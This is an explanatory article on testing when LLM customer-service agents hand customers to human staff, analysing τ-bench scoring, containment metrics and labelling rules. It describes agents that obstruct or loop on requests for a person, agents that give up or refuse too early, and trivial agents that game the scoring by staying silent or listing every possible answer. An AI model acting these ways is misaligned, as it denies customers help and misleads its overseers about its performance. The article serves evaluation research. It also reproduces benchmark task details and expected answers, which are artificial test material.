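# Evaluating whether LLM customer-service agents transfer customers to humans at the right moments

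## The transfer decision and how it is tested

Many companies answer customers with a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model (LLM) reads the customer's messages, writes replies, and looks up or changes records through software functions the company has connected to it. Most of these agents can also transfer the conversation to a human employee (also called a handoff or an escalation). Tests of transfers check whether an agent transfers customers when, and only when, it should.

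### A refund over the limit

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that her new espresso machine arrived cracked and she wants her $640 back. The agent asks for her email address, finds the order and confirms the price and delivery date. Under the shop's rules, the agent may approve refunds of up to $500, and a member of staff must approve anything larger. The agent should tell her this and transfer her to a member of staff, with the order number and complaint attached, without issuing any refund.

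The shop's written rules are the agent's policy, which the model receives along with the conversation. The functions are its tools. Here, one finds a customer by email address and another issues a refund. These tools read and write the customer database, which holds the orders and payments. The transfer tool passes the conversation to staff. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of test tasks of this kind for an imaginary retailer and an imaginary airline. Its transfer tool is called `transfer_to_human_agents`, and apart from a calculator it is the only tool that does not read or write the database.

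Real customers are slow to recruit and don't tell a story the same way every time, so test builders have a second language model play the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. This model is called the simulated customer, or user simulator. In τ-bench, the instructions specify the customer's identity, request and preferences, and sometimes a mood (one customer is in debt, sad and very brief). The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and ends the run with a stop signal. For the espresso machine, the instructions might give a name, the fault, and an unwillingness to take store credit. The test writer decides whether the customer also asks for a person, and how long she keeps asking.

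### Four results, timing and obstruction

A transfer is due when the agent should make one under a labelling rule set in advance. Each labelled conversation then has one of four possible results.

| | Agent transfers | Agent does not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer due | Correct | Missed transfer |
| No transfer due | Unnecessary transfer | Correct, as far as the transfer goes |

The $640 refund belongs in the top row. If the price were $60, nearly the same conversation would belong in the bottom row, because the agent could pay the refund itself and would have no reason to involve staff. The single cell for missed transfers covers several different failures. The agent might pay the $640 without authority, wrongly tell the customer that she has no claim, or keep asking for photographs until she gives up.

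Even the yes-or-no question can be hard to answer from a transcript. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), which presents a method for checking transcripts against written policies, includes an escalation task of 371 dialogues, each with a true-or-false verdict. Mazza and Levi attribute the task's difficulty to the need to combine evidence from several turns. A true-or-false verdict also omits when the transfer came and what the customer had to do to get it, both of which matter to her.

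A transfer is late if it was due but came after the window set in the label. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a randomised field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Some workers supervised an AI agent on standardised issues and took over when monitoring software flagged a chat or when they saw trouble themselves. The others handled every chat themselves. Takeovers preserved service quality when the issue was beyond the agent's ability. They helped less when the software flagged a chat because the customer was already frustrated, and workers who took over those chats sent fewer messages and were slower to offer solutions unprompted. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to timing. However, the experiment randomised which workers supervised the agent,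 but not when they took over, and angry customers may be harder to satisfy at any point, so the comparison supports early transfer but does not prove that it works better.

Obstruction is a separate fault, in which a customer clearly asks for a person, the rules entitle her to one, and the agent delays, deflects or denies the request. Suppose a shop's policy promises a human to anyone who asks. An agent that answers three requests with more offers of help and transfers the customer on the fourth has made the required transfer late. If the customer gives up after the third request, the agent has missed the transfer. A tally of final outcomes would count the first conversation as a success despite the delay. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, describes bank customers in a similar position, stuck in repetitive loops of unhelpful chatbot text and unable to reach a representative.

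However, whether a customer is entitled to a human depends on the policy. Under both τ-bench policies, the agent should transfer a customer if and only if the request falls outside the scope of its actions, so an agent that doesn't transfer a customer who merely prefers a human is following the rules.

### Transfer, refusal and stopping

When an agent cannot fulfill a request, it should transfer the customer in some cases and simply refuse in others. The airline policy in τ-bench has examples of both. The agent should refuse to change the flights on a basic economy ticket, because nobody may modify those tickets. It should also refuse to change the number of people in a booking, which the policy describes as something "even a human agent cannot assist with". But if a passenger has flown one leg of a trip and wants to cancel the rest, the agent should transfer them, because it cannot help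 and the policy sends such cases to staff.

A correct refusal is a complete answer because it tells the customer that her request will not be granted, and ideally why. An agent that simply stops gives her neither an answer nor a transfer to a human, however helpful its wording. It might promise that a colleague will be in touch without calling the transfer tool, give her a phone number and say goodbye, or repeat itself until the test runs out of turns.

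Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, distinguish four ways a test conversation can end: the agent resolves the matter, the agent transfers the customer, the request counts as out of scope, or the turns run out. To pass, a conversation must end in success, an appropriate transfer or an appropriate out-of-scope reply, and meet several other conditions. Their rule-based checker can confirm that a conversation ended, but not whether a refusal or transfer was right, so they use a language model to judge that from the transcript.

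Live-service records are a less precise measure of transfers. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, the guide to analytics in its agent-building product Copilot Studio, defines a session as escalated once the transfer step runs, whether or not the conversation reaches a member of staff. Databases are even less useful, because refusing, transferring and stopping can all leave the customer's records unchanged. This matters for τ-bench, which scores a run largely by the final state of the database.

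### Why the two errors pull against each other

An agent can completely avoid one type of transfer error and still be useless in practice. If it transfers every customer, it never misses a necessary transfer, but it saves no work. If it never transfers anyone, it makes no unnecessary transfers, but it leaves some customers with an error or without a remedy. Instructing an agent to transfer more readily will tend to reduce missed transfers and increase unnecessary ones. Only an agent that is better at distinguishing conversations that need a human from those that don't can reduce both.

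Models differ a good deal in how readily they escalate by default. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model received a hint about how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then either acted on the prediction or passed the decision to a human. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. For GPT-5-mini it was 53%, so the model was as likely to act as to escalate on predictions little better than a coin toss. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, it was 91%. These tasks were not support conversations, and the figures do not carry over to them, but a company that swaps one model for another cannot assume that transfer behaviour will stay the same.

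Human front-line staff face the same choice. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model it as a list of possible fixes, each with its own handling time and chance of success. After a failed fix, the worker tries the next one or transfers the customer to a more skilled and usually costlier colleague. The transfer is "warm" if the worker stays to explain the case and "cold" if the customer arrives without context. Customers in their survey preferred warm transfers even when they meant a longer wait. Chatbots can typically manage only cold ones, so an unnecessary transfer takes up staff time and often makes the customer start over.

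A test report needs separate figures for unneeded transfers and missed ones. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports handoff precision and handoff recall above 90% for an LLM agent that questions customers in bank-style fraud and distress cases and routes them. Precision is the share of the agent's transfers that were needed, and recall is the share of needed transfers that the agent made. An agent that transferred everybody would have a recall of 100%, but its precision would fall to the share of all conversations that needed a transfer. How much weight to give each error depends on its consequences.

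### Containment rate

Companies often track a simpler measure, the containment rate, which is the share of conversations that end without a human taking part. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) uses a slightly narrower version, which leaves out only the conversations that go to a human "for quality reasons". *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) lists containment among the most common industry measures and explains its appeal with an estimate by the consultancy Forrester that a containment rate of 25% would save one organisation more than $13 million over three years. Researchers used containment much less, since most of their systems had no staff to receive a transfer.

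The trouble with the measure shows up in a little arithmetic. Let *d* be the share of all conversations in which a transfer is due, *m* the share with a missed transfer and *u* the share with an unnecessary one. The agent transfers in *d* − *m* + *u* of conversations, so

containment rate = 1 − *d* + *m* − *u*.

A missed transfer raises the containment rate as much as avoiding an unnecessary one does. If transfers are due in 100 conversations out of 1,000, a faultless agent has a containment rate of 90%. An agent that makes only 20 of those transfers and no others has a rate of 98%. An agent that misses 50 and makes 50 unnecessary ones has the same 90% rate as the faultless agent. According to a chapter on chatbot dashboards from the technical publisher Manning, some contained calls fail and some transferred calls are successes.

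Customers who give up also make the figure look better. Microsoft's scheme for generative AI agents counts a session as resolved by implication if it times out with nothing waiting for the customer's input. That group can include both a customer who got what she came for and one who read a useless answer and closed the window, and both conversations count as contained.

A company that rewards containment alone will therefore come to miss more transfers, even if nobody intends it. A team that tests two versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the one with the higher containment rate will tend to keep the version in which the agent makes one more attempt to help before transferring the customer. Small (2026), in *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots*, argues that companies trap people in loops because they measure success by deflecting customers. He cites a Qualtrics report in which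 nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, although that figure does not separate customers who could not reach a person from those who got a poor answer.

Better evidence on incentives comes from human staff. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes a US bank that introduced a new scorecard in April 2018, linking bonuses and shift assignments to a productivity score in which transfers counted heavily. On calls about access to online banking, the median transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after. In the laboratory, participants who paid a penalty for each transfer cut their transfers by more than the penalty justified. This evidence comes from people working for money, which language models do not do. A falling transfer rate also cannot by itself show whether the lost transfers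 should have been made. The bank's managers wanted to discourage only transfers of issues that take little time to resolve, and they could not tell from a drop in the overall rate whether they had succeeded.

### The order of work

To test transfers, evaluators first check what the agent's existing score measures, because a benchmark total may combine transfers with refunds, bookings and refusals, or barely reflect them. They then set a rule for labelling when the agent should transfer a customer. They should label the cases before the agent runs, so that its behaviour doesn't influence their judgement of what it should have done. They choose the test customers based on these labels. Some customers must ask for a person and keep asking, so that evaluators can see whether the agent obstructs such requests.

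After the runs, people or an LLM judge (a language model that grades a transcript against a written rubric) read the transcripts for details the tool calls don't record, such as how many times the customer had to ask. The testers then count missed and unnecessary transfers separately and weight each type by how serious its consequences are. Finally, they compare the results with live service, where customers hang up, staff are busy, and the share of conversations that need a person may differ greatly from the share in the test.

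## What the τ-bench scores say about transfers

Yao and colleagues score each τ-bench conversation 1 or 0, mostly by comparing the final customer database with the expected one, which is quick and requires no human judgement. This works well for bookings and refunds, but a transfer leaves no record in the database, so an agent can score well on many tasks without transferring the customers who need it.

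### One episode from start to score

An episode is one complete test conversation. In a retail task from the τ-bench paper, the simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Under her hidden instruction, if she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She has to choose because the retail policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once.

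The simulated customer opens with a request. At each step, the agent then either sends a message or calls one tool. It must identify Mei by her email address, or by her name and postcode, then look up the order and work out both amounts. Before it files the return, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. Yao and colleagues allow the agent at most 30 messages and tool calls combined. The episode ends when the simulated customer sends the stop signal.

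Some test programs might instead end the run as soon as the agent calls the transfer tool. Evaluators who adapt the benchmark should check which rule their copy follows, because if the conversation continues after a transfer, the agent can still pay a refund that staff were supposed to decide on.

The score, or reward, is the product of two parts, each of which is 0 or 1:

*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output

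The first part, *r*_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would produce. The second, *r*_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the task requires. In Mei's task, the agent must return the water bottle, refund her credit card, and change nothing else, and its messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that files the return but mentions only one of the figures scores 0.

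Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may not be enough to show that the agent behaved correctly. An agent could break the policy by filing Mei's return without asking her to confirm it, and still score 1. Transfers have the same problem, because the reward depends only on the database and the agent's messages, and calling the transfer tool changes neither.

### Four agents on a no-change task

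In a no-change task, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, a documentation page for a benchmarking toolkit, reproduces an example from the airline domain. A customer called Raj Sanchez wants to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia, but only if he gets a refund. If the agent says he can't cancel, he is instructed to reply that a customer support representative approved the cancellation. The answer key lists two look-ups, of his profile and his booking, and no information that the agent must give him.

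The agent should refuse here. If Raj had already flown one leg of the trip, the policy would require a transfer instead. The database stays the same in both versions, so both are no-change tasks.

Suppose four hypothetical agents each handle both versions. The first transfers Raj, and the second tells him he can't have the refund. The third, the obstructing agent, answers every request, including his requests for a person, with another question about his booking until he gives up. The fourth, the silent agent, sends empty messages.

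| Agent | Original task (refusal due) | One leg flown (transfer due) | Score in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | Unnecessary transfer | Correct | 1 |
| Refuses | Correct | Missed transfer | 1 |
| Obstructs | No clear answer | Missed transfer | 1 |
| Stays silent | No answer | Missed transfer | 1 |

All eight conversations get full marks. No agent changed the database, so *r*_action is 1, and the task requires no particular information, so *r*_output is 1 as well. The agents would get the same score without making the two look-ups, because reading a record doesn't change it.

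The state check catches an agent that believes Raj's story about the representative and cancels the booking. In the espresso machine case, it would catch an agent that paid the $640 without authority, but not one that denied the claim or wore the customer down.

### The same agents on a solvable task

Mei's task is solvable, meaning the agent can do what the customer wants within its policy. If it files the return and gives both figures, it scores 1. All four agents from Raj's task score 0 because none of them files the return.

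The state check therefore separates the agent that completes the task from the other four, but it gives an unnecessary transfer the same score as not responding. The transfer is much better for Mei, since it at least connects her to someone who can file the return.

Under this check, an unnecessary transfer lowers the score only if it stops the agent from finishing the work. An agent that files the return, gives both figures and then transfers Mei to a member of staff for no reason still scores 1.

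If a developer replaced every transfer in a set of τ-bench runs with a refusal and changed nothing else, the scores would stay the same. The scores can therefore show that an agent avoids forbidden changes and completes permitted ones, but not whether it can tell when a customer needs a human.

### The agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a trivial agent that returns empty responses. It scored 38% on the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% on the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). The airline score is higher because the agent should change nothing in a much larger share of the airline tasks.

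They also describe a weakness in benchmarks like τ-bench, which looks for the required text anywhere in the agent's messages, so an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. An agent that output all the data scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, passing one more airline task and about four more retail tasks than an agent that stayed silent.

In the original τ-bench paper, the best airline score was 35.2%, from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the silent agent beat every model tested. This doesn't mean that silence would have served customers better than GPT-4o, which could pass some of the tasks that require a booking or a refund, while the silent agent can never pass any of them. Recent models score far higher than GPT-4o, but the comparison still matters because up to 38 points of any airline score on the original tasks can come from conversations in which a transfer,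 a refusal and silence all count as success.

In the τ-bench paper, Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, and its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, far below the silent agent's. If the silent agent passes a task, an active agent will usually fail it only by changing something it should have left alone. So without the policy, GPT-4o was probably granting many requests that it should have refused or passed to staff.

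Evaluators can make the score more informative by reporting the no-change tasks separately. Suppose an agent passes all 19 airline tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, and 21 of the other 31. It scores 80% overall but passes only 68% of the tasks that require it to do something. The separate score for no-change tasks still would not show how many customers the agent transferred correctly, because the scoring ignores the transfer call.

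### Consistency over repeated runs

Both the agent and the simulated customer can word their messages differently each time, so an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. A single run per task hides this. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

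C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. In other words, the formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes.

Suppose an agent correctly transfers Raj in 6 of 8 runs of the version in which he has flown one leg. Of the 28 possible pairs of runs, 15 contain two correct transfers, so pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%.

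| *k* | Groups with only correct transfers | All groups | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| 2 | 15 | 28 | 54% |
| 4 | 15 | 70 | 21% |
| 6 | 1 | 28 | 4% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The agent might still be able to succeed eight times in a row, despite the zero in the last row. If its true success rate were 75%, it would do so about 10% of the time. With eight runs, the estimate of pass^8 for one task can only be 0 or 1, so evaluators need many more runs or many tasks to average over.

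A similar measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For the same eight runs, pass@2 is 96% and pass@3 is 100%. It suits work where someone can try several solutions and keep the best, such as writing code that a test can check. It suits transfers less well, because a customer who needs a human can't rerun the conversation.

Averaging pass^k over tasks also distinguishes between agents with the same plain success rate. An agent that transfers correctly in 75% of runs on every task has a pass^k that falls quickly as *k* rises, while one that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest stays at 75% for every *k*. The second agent is easier to fix because its developers can find and work on the conversations it gets wrong. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from over 60% on single runs to under 25% when all eight runs had to succeed.

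But pass^k has the same faults as the score it is calculated from. The agent in the table transferred Raj in six runs. If it refused to help him in the other two, τ-bench would count all eight as successes, and its pass^8 would be 100%. The silent agent behaves identically every time, so it scores 38% for every *k*. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, and includes three runs of the airline tasks from the benchmark's second version. Without the checks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed all three runs on 36% of these tasks. This is slightly below the silent agent's score on the original tasks, although the two versions of the tasks differ.

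### The five criteria of τ²-bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. The simulated customer can restart an imaginary phone, switch its airplane mode on or off, or check its signal. The agent controls the company's records but must talk the customer through any change to the phone. The new version also has five ways to score a task, and the writer of each task chooses which apply.

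| Criterion | What it checks | What it reveals about transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Database check | Whether the final records match the required ones | Nothing, if the transfer tool writes no record |
| Status assertions | Whether specific conditions hold at the end, such as a working connection | Only whether the problem remained at the end |
| Natural-language assertions | Whether a written statement about the conversation is true | Potentially how the agent treated a request for a human |
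| Communicated information | Whether the agent's messages contain required facts | Nothing about the tool call itself |
| Action matching | Whether every expected tool call appears in the run | Whether the agent made a due transfer |

Action matching is the simplest way to detect a missed transfer. If the answer key for the second version of Raj's task included the transfer call, the agent that transfers him would pass and the other three would fail. However, action matching only checks for expected calls, so it doesn't penalise an extra transfer on a task where none was due. It also ignores timing, so an agent that refuses Raj five times before transferring him would pass, just like one that transfers him promptly.

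A natural-language assertion could cover the delay, but a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether it is true. An assertion in a task file also may not affect the score. The file for Raj's original task contains one, but *Think Before You Act* describes the benchmark's own scoring as based on the final database and the required communication. Evaluators therefore need to check which of the criteria in the file count towards the score.

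Another solution is to have the transfer tool write a record to the database. Karta's *transfer_to_human_representative()*, a documentation page for a different set of agent tests, describes a tool that adds a contact record. A state check can then distinguish a transfer from a refusal or silence. If the record includes the agent's summary of the problem, the test should not require the summary to match exactly, or it will fail correct transfers because of their wording.

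### The telecom tasks that require a transfer

Barres and colleagues built the telecom tasks from small faults, each with a function that creates the fault, the tool calls that fix it, and conditions that should hold afterwards. They combined these faults automatically to produce 2,285 tasks and selected 114 for the standard test. According to their paper, telecom scores depend only on the status assertions.

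*Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an unofficial guide to the benchmark's files, describes an exception in the task-generating code. Neither the agent nor the customer can fix some faults, such as a SIM card locked with a PIN. For a task with such a fault, the answer key requires a call to `transfer_to_human_agents`, and the scoring adds action matching to the assertions. An agent that refuses, obstructs or stays silent fails the task, so these tasks do test for missed transfers.

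According to the guide, only 32 of the 2,285 tasks (1.4%) require a transfer. An agent that fixed every fixable phone but never transferred anyone would score 98.6% on the full set. If the 114 standard tasks were a random sample, they would include one or two that require a transfer. But they were selected to balance the types of problem and the number of faults, so the actual number may differ. Anyone using the telecom score as evidence about transfers would need to count these tasks in the version they run.

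### Why an early transfer fails

In most telecom tasks, the agent can solve the problem, and it fails if it transfers the customer before doing so. In one example, the customer's mobile data is off. The agent should ask the customer to switch it on, and at the end of the run the test checks that data is on and that a speed test gives an excellent result. If the agent transfers the customer straight away, it scores 0 because data is still off at the end.

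Most tasks combine several faults, and Barres and colleagues checked that each task stays unsolved until every fault is fixed. An agent that fixes three of four faults and then transfers the customer therefore scores 0, the same as an agent that transfers her after her first message. A real customer might be better off with the first agent, since the staff member would have less left to fix.

*Think Before You Act* identifies giving up too early as the main failure on these tasks, but it makes this claim in its description of the benchmark and doesn't support it with a count of failures. The claim covers premature refusals as well as premature transfers, because "giving up" includes telling the customer that nothing more can be done.

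The paper's results are consistent with the claim. Its program, JevAct, turns the telecom policy into a checklist of steps for each type of problem. When the agent is about to transfer the customer or give up, a separate model estimates from the conversation whether the problem is fixed and which steps the agent has tried or ruled out. If a required step remains, the program discards the agent's message, lists the missing steps, and gives the agent one chance to write a new message. The program also checks changes to the company's records against the policy. For five of the eight tested models, the table shows the share of the 114 telecom tasks that each model passed in all three runs.

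| Model | Without JevAct | With JevAct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.5% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.9% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.6% | 82.5% |

All eight models improved, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The experiment tested the whole program, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from stopping early transfers and refusals. The gain also depended on which model simulated the customer. The main experiment used GPT-4.1. With gpt-oss-120b instead, the score changed by −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4), so there was no clear effect.

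Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available in autumn 2026, passed 99.1% of the telecom tasks at least once in three runs without JevAct, but only 74.6% in all three. It could therefore solve almost every task, but not consistently. Part of the difficulty is guiding the customer. When Barres and colleagues let the agents they tested operate the phone directly, success rates were around 20 percentage points higher.

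Agents score higher on these tasks by persisting, because the fault is nearly always fixable and under the policy the agent should work through the steps. At a company that promises a human to anyone who asks, the same persistence can keep customers from reaching one. JevAct's checklist, as the paper describes it, covers whether the problem is fixed and which steps remain, but not whether the customer has asked for a person. The program could therefore reject the agent's transfer and prompt more troubleshooting even after the customer has asked. A developer using such a check at that company would need to exempt customers who are entitled to a transfer on request.

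The check also worked poorly in the airline domain. In offline tests, it flagged 26% of the transfers and refusals in conversations that the agent had otherwise handled successfully, so the researchers switched it off for the airline tasks. An airline agent often has nothing to troubleshoot, and it may be right to refuse or transfer as soon as it has checked the booking.

### Errors in the tasks

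A wrong answer key can penalise an agent for a correct transfer or refusal. For example, the airline policy sets the current date to 15 May 2024, so an agent asked to book a flight on an earlier date should say that it can't. If the answer key includes a booking, the agent fails the task for declining.

Such errors are common in the original airline tasks. HAL, a leaderboard of agent tests run at Princeton University, lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known issues. Its main results now use a cleaned set, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that set includes impossible past dates among the reasons for removing tasks. Princeton recalculated all its measures on the remaining tasks. Removing all 24 would leave only 26 tasks, each worth almost four percentage points, so small differences between agents on a set of this size mean little.

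Sierra, the company whose researchers created τ-bench, has also made corrections. It announced that τ³-bench includes fixes from the community across the existing domains, and Barres dates the release to 18 March 2026 on his website. An agent's score can therefore change between versions even if the agent doesn't, so comparisons are reliable only when both agents were tested on the same version. The silent agent's 38% also comes from the original tasks, so anyone using a corrected set should rerun a silent agent on it, which requires few resources.

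Correcting the tasks removes unfair failures, but the state check still doesn't detect transfer calls. On a perfectly labelled no-change task, an agent that refused the customer when it should have transferred her would still score 1, unless the score also included action matching or something similar.

### τ-Banking and unknown tools

τ³-bench also has a new domain, τ-Banking, in which the agent works for an imaginary financial company. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, gave it 97 tasks and a collection of 698 documents, which contain the product details and the internal procedures. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead. The simulated customers follow conditional rules about what to do next, which gives the test writers closer control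 over how a conversation develops.

The score again depends on the final database. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best single-run result in the paper, 25.5%, and no tested system passed more than 13.4% of the tasks in all four of its runs. Even when the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed only 39.7%. Both models now have stronger successors, so these scores show how hard the domain was at its release rather than the limit of current agents.

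Shi and colleagues took more precautions against easy passes than were taken for the original benchmark. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each task's expected final database. After the main experiments, the team reread the conversations to look for loopholes and trivial strategies that could succeed.

τ-Banking also complicates the question of when a request is beyond an agent's abilities. The agent starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in the documents, so it can use them only after finding the right page. An agent that hasn't found the tool for a request may reasonably conclude that it cannot help and that the customer needs a human. If the tool exists and the task requires its use, the transfer is unnecessary and the agent fails, but the cause is a poor search rather than a poor judgement about transfers. To tell these apart, evaluators have to look at what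 the agent had read before it gave up, which the final database doesn't record.

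## Deciding when a transfer was due

Before evaluators can count missed transfers, they have to decide which customers needed one. They write a label for each test case before any agent runs. A bare yes or no leaves out too much. For the $640 espresso machine, the label could have five entries:

- Ground: the refund exceeds the agent's $500 limit, and staff can approve it.
- Evidence: the price on the order record.
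- Window: from the turn in which the agent could first see that price to two turns later.
- Acceptable alternative: a call from staff at a fixed time, if nobody is free.
- Forbidden: paying any part of the refund.

The writer can't know in which turn the price will come up, because the conversation hasn't happened yet. Instead, she describes the event that makes the transfer due, and the evaluators later look for that event in the transcript.

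### Five grounds for a transfer

In the espresso machine example, the agent has a refund tool but lacks the authority to use it for this amount. In other cases it has no suitable tool. The label writer can usually tell whether the agent could have handled the request from the tool list, the limits in the policy and the customer's record. This is harder when a limit is loosely worded. "Refunds of up to $500" could apply to each payment, each order or each customer, and if it applies to each payment, the agent could pay the $640 as two refunds of $320. The label writer should ask the shop what it meant and correct the policy, or the test will penalise agents for a gap in their instructions.

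Sometimes a rule requires a human even though the agent could do the job. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026), Elliott, a consumer advocate, describes a Georgia law on health insurance that takes effect in 2027. Insurers may use AI to speed up requests for treatment approval, but a human must review and approve every refusal. Because the rule depends on the answer the customer will get, the label must state that answer. The law requires a person to make the decision but not to join the chat, so an insurer could have its agent send the file to a reviewer and tell the customer when to expect a reply. Colorado's new law gives people a right to ask for human review of certain automated decisions, and the reviewer must have the power to overturn them, so passing the customer to someone without that power would not be enough.

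High risk is harder to judge. Suppose the espresso machine cost $60 and the customer mentions that it gave her an electric shock. The agent can pay the refund, but most shops would want an employee to hear about the shock. The evidence is her remark, which the agent can't check in the database. Label writers can reduce guesswork by listing the triggers in advance (an injury, a fraud in progress, talk of self-harm) and adding a few borderline examples. They should also specify what the agent must do before a transfer. For example, if a thief is using the customer's card and the agent has a tool to freeze it, the agent should do that first.

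When a customer asks for a person, the evidence that a transfer was due is her words together with a rule that entitles her to one. "Let me talk to a person" is a clear request. "Are you a real person?" is a question about the agent, and "Can someone sort this out?" may or may not be a request for a human. A request can also be conditional ("if you can't refund me, put me through"), and then the transfer is due only once the condition is met. Elliott describes the case of Amy Pollick, a PayPal customer whose account had been emptied by hackers. PayPal's assistant offered to connect her to a human, she typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer. This happened four times. Evaluators should label accepting an offer as a request, because a search of her messages for the word "human" would find none.

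This ground for a transfer is independent of the others. It applies even when the customer wants a $60 refund that the agent could pay in seconds. Treating it as part of "the agent couldn't help" would make every refusal to transfer such a customer look correct.

Finally, a transfer may be due because the agent has failed too many times. The company has to choose the limit, and the label needs a definition of failure. A workable definition counts a failure when the customer reports that the problem remains and the agent either repeats itself or has nothing left to try. Counting only distinct fixes would miss an agent that keeps giving the same useless answer. If every message that leaves the problem unsolved counted, an agent working properly through a phone's four faults could reach the limit before the last repair.

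Companies face a similar difficulty with live chats. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) reports that Steven Fulop, who heads a New York business association, objected to the city's proposed chatbot rules by asking how anyone decides whether a chatbot has really solved a problem. In a simulation, the test writer created the problem and knows whether it has been solved.

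### Policy, solvability and experts

The written policy is the obvious source of labels for when a transfer was due. The comparison is fair because every agent is judged by the same rules and has been given them. But policies don't cover every case, and a policy can be bad for customers. For example, if the policy said never to transfer anyone, an agent that never did would get a perfect score.

A solvability check determines whether any sequence of permitted actions leads from the starting state of the test world to a final state that would satisfy the customer. The starting state includes the records and anything the customer controls. An action is permitted if the agent has the tool, the policy allows the step at that point, and the customer gives any consent it needs. The case of the $60 machine is solvable because the agent can check the customer's identity, find the order and pay the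 refund. The case of the $640 machine is not, because every sequence that ends in a refund includes a payment the agent may not make.

When the agent can't solve a case, the right response may still be a refusal rather than a transfer. Evaluators can tell which by running the same check again with the actions available to staff.

| Agent can reach the goal | Staff can reach the goal | Correct response | Example |
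|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Help the customer | $60 refund |
| No | Yes | Transfer her | $640 refund |
| No | No | Refuse and explain | Changing a basic economy flight |

A test writer or a strong agent can show that a case is solvable by supplying one sequence of actions that works. Showing that a case is unsolvable requires ruling out every possible sequence. This is easy when a rule, such as the refund limit, blocks a step that every solution needs. Otherwise, a program may have to search through the possible sequences. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences of 6 steps and a trillion of 12. Even if a strong agent fails on every run, the case may still be solvable, because the solution may be hard to find.

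Whether a transfer was due also depends on what the customer would accept. If her hidden instructions say that a replacement machine would do, and the agent is allowed to send one, the agent can resolve the $640 case without a transfer. The label will be vague unless its writer specifies these preferences clearly.

Experienced service staff can judge cases that neither the policy nor the check covers. They would read the policy, the tool list and the customer's hidden instructions, without seeing any agent's transcript, and decide whether the customer needs a person. They are the most likely to notice the electric shock, but they may also carry over habits from their own workplaces, where perhaps a supervisor always waived the limit. Two or more experts should label each case independently and give their reasons, because two who both answer "transfer" for different reasons will disagree about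 when. Evaluators need to measure agreement between these experts, just as they do between people who grade transcripts.

The table compares the three sources on hypothetical cases. The expert column is a guess at what experienced staff would say.

| Case | Policy | Solvability check | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $640 refund, and she will accept nothing else | Due | Due | Due |
| $640 refund, but she would accept a replacement that the agent may send | Due if she insists on the refund | Not due | Divided |
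| $60 refund, the machine gave her a shock, and the policy doesn't mention injuries | Not due | Not due | Due |
| $60 refund, she asks for a person, and the policy promises one | Due | Not due | Divided, as some would offer the refund first |

Policy is the best starting point. The solvability check can then catch errors, and experts can settle what the policy leaves open. When the experts overrule the policy, the evaluators should change its text and give the agent the new version, so that they don't grade the agent against a rule it was never given. They can set aside the cases on which the experts still disagree and report them separately.

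### When the right decision depends on the agent

A task that one agent can solve may be too hard for the agent under test. Claude Opus 5.5 could solve almost every τ²-bench telecom task, while GPT-4.1 passed few of them consistently. A customer served by GPT-4.1 may be better off with a human, even though a better agent would have fixed her phone.

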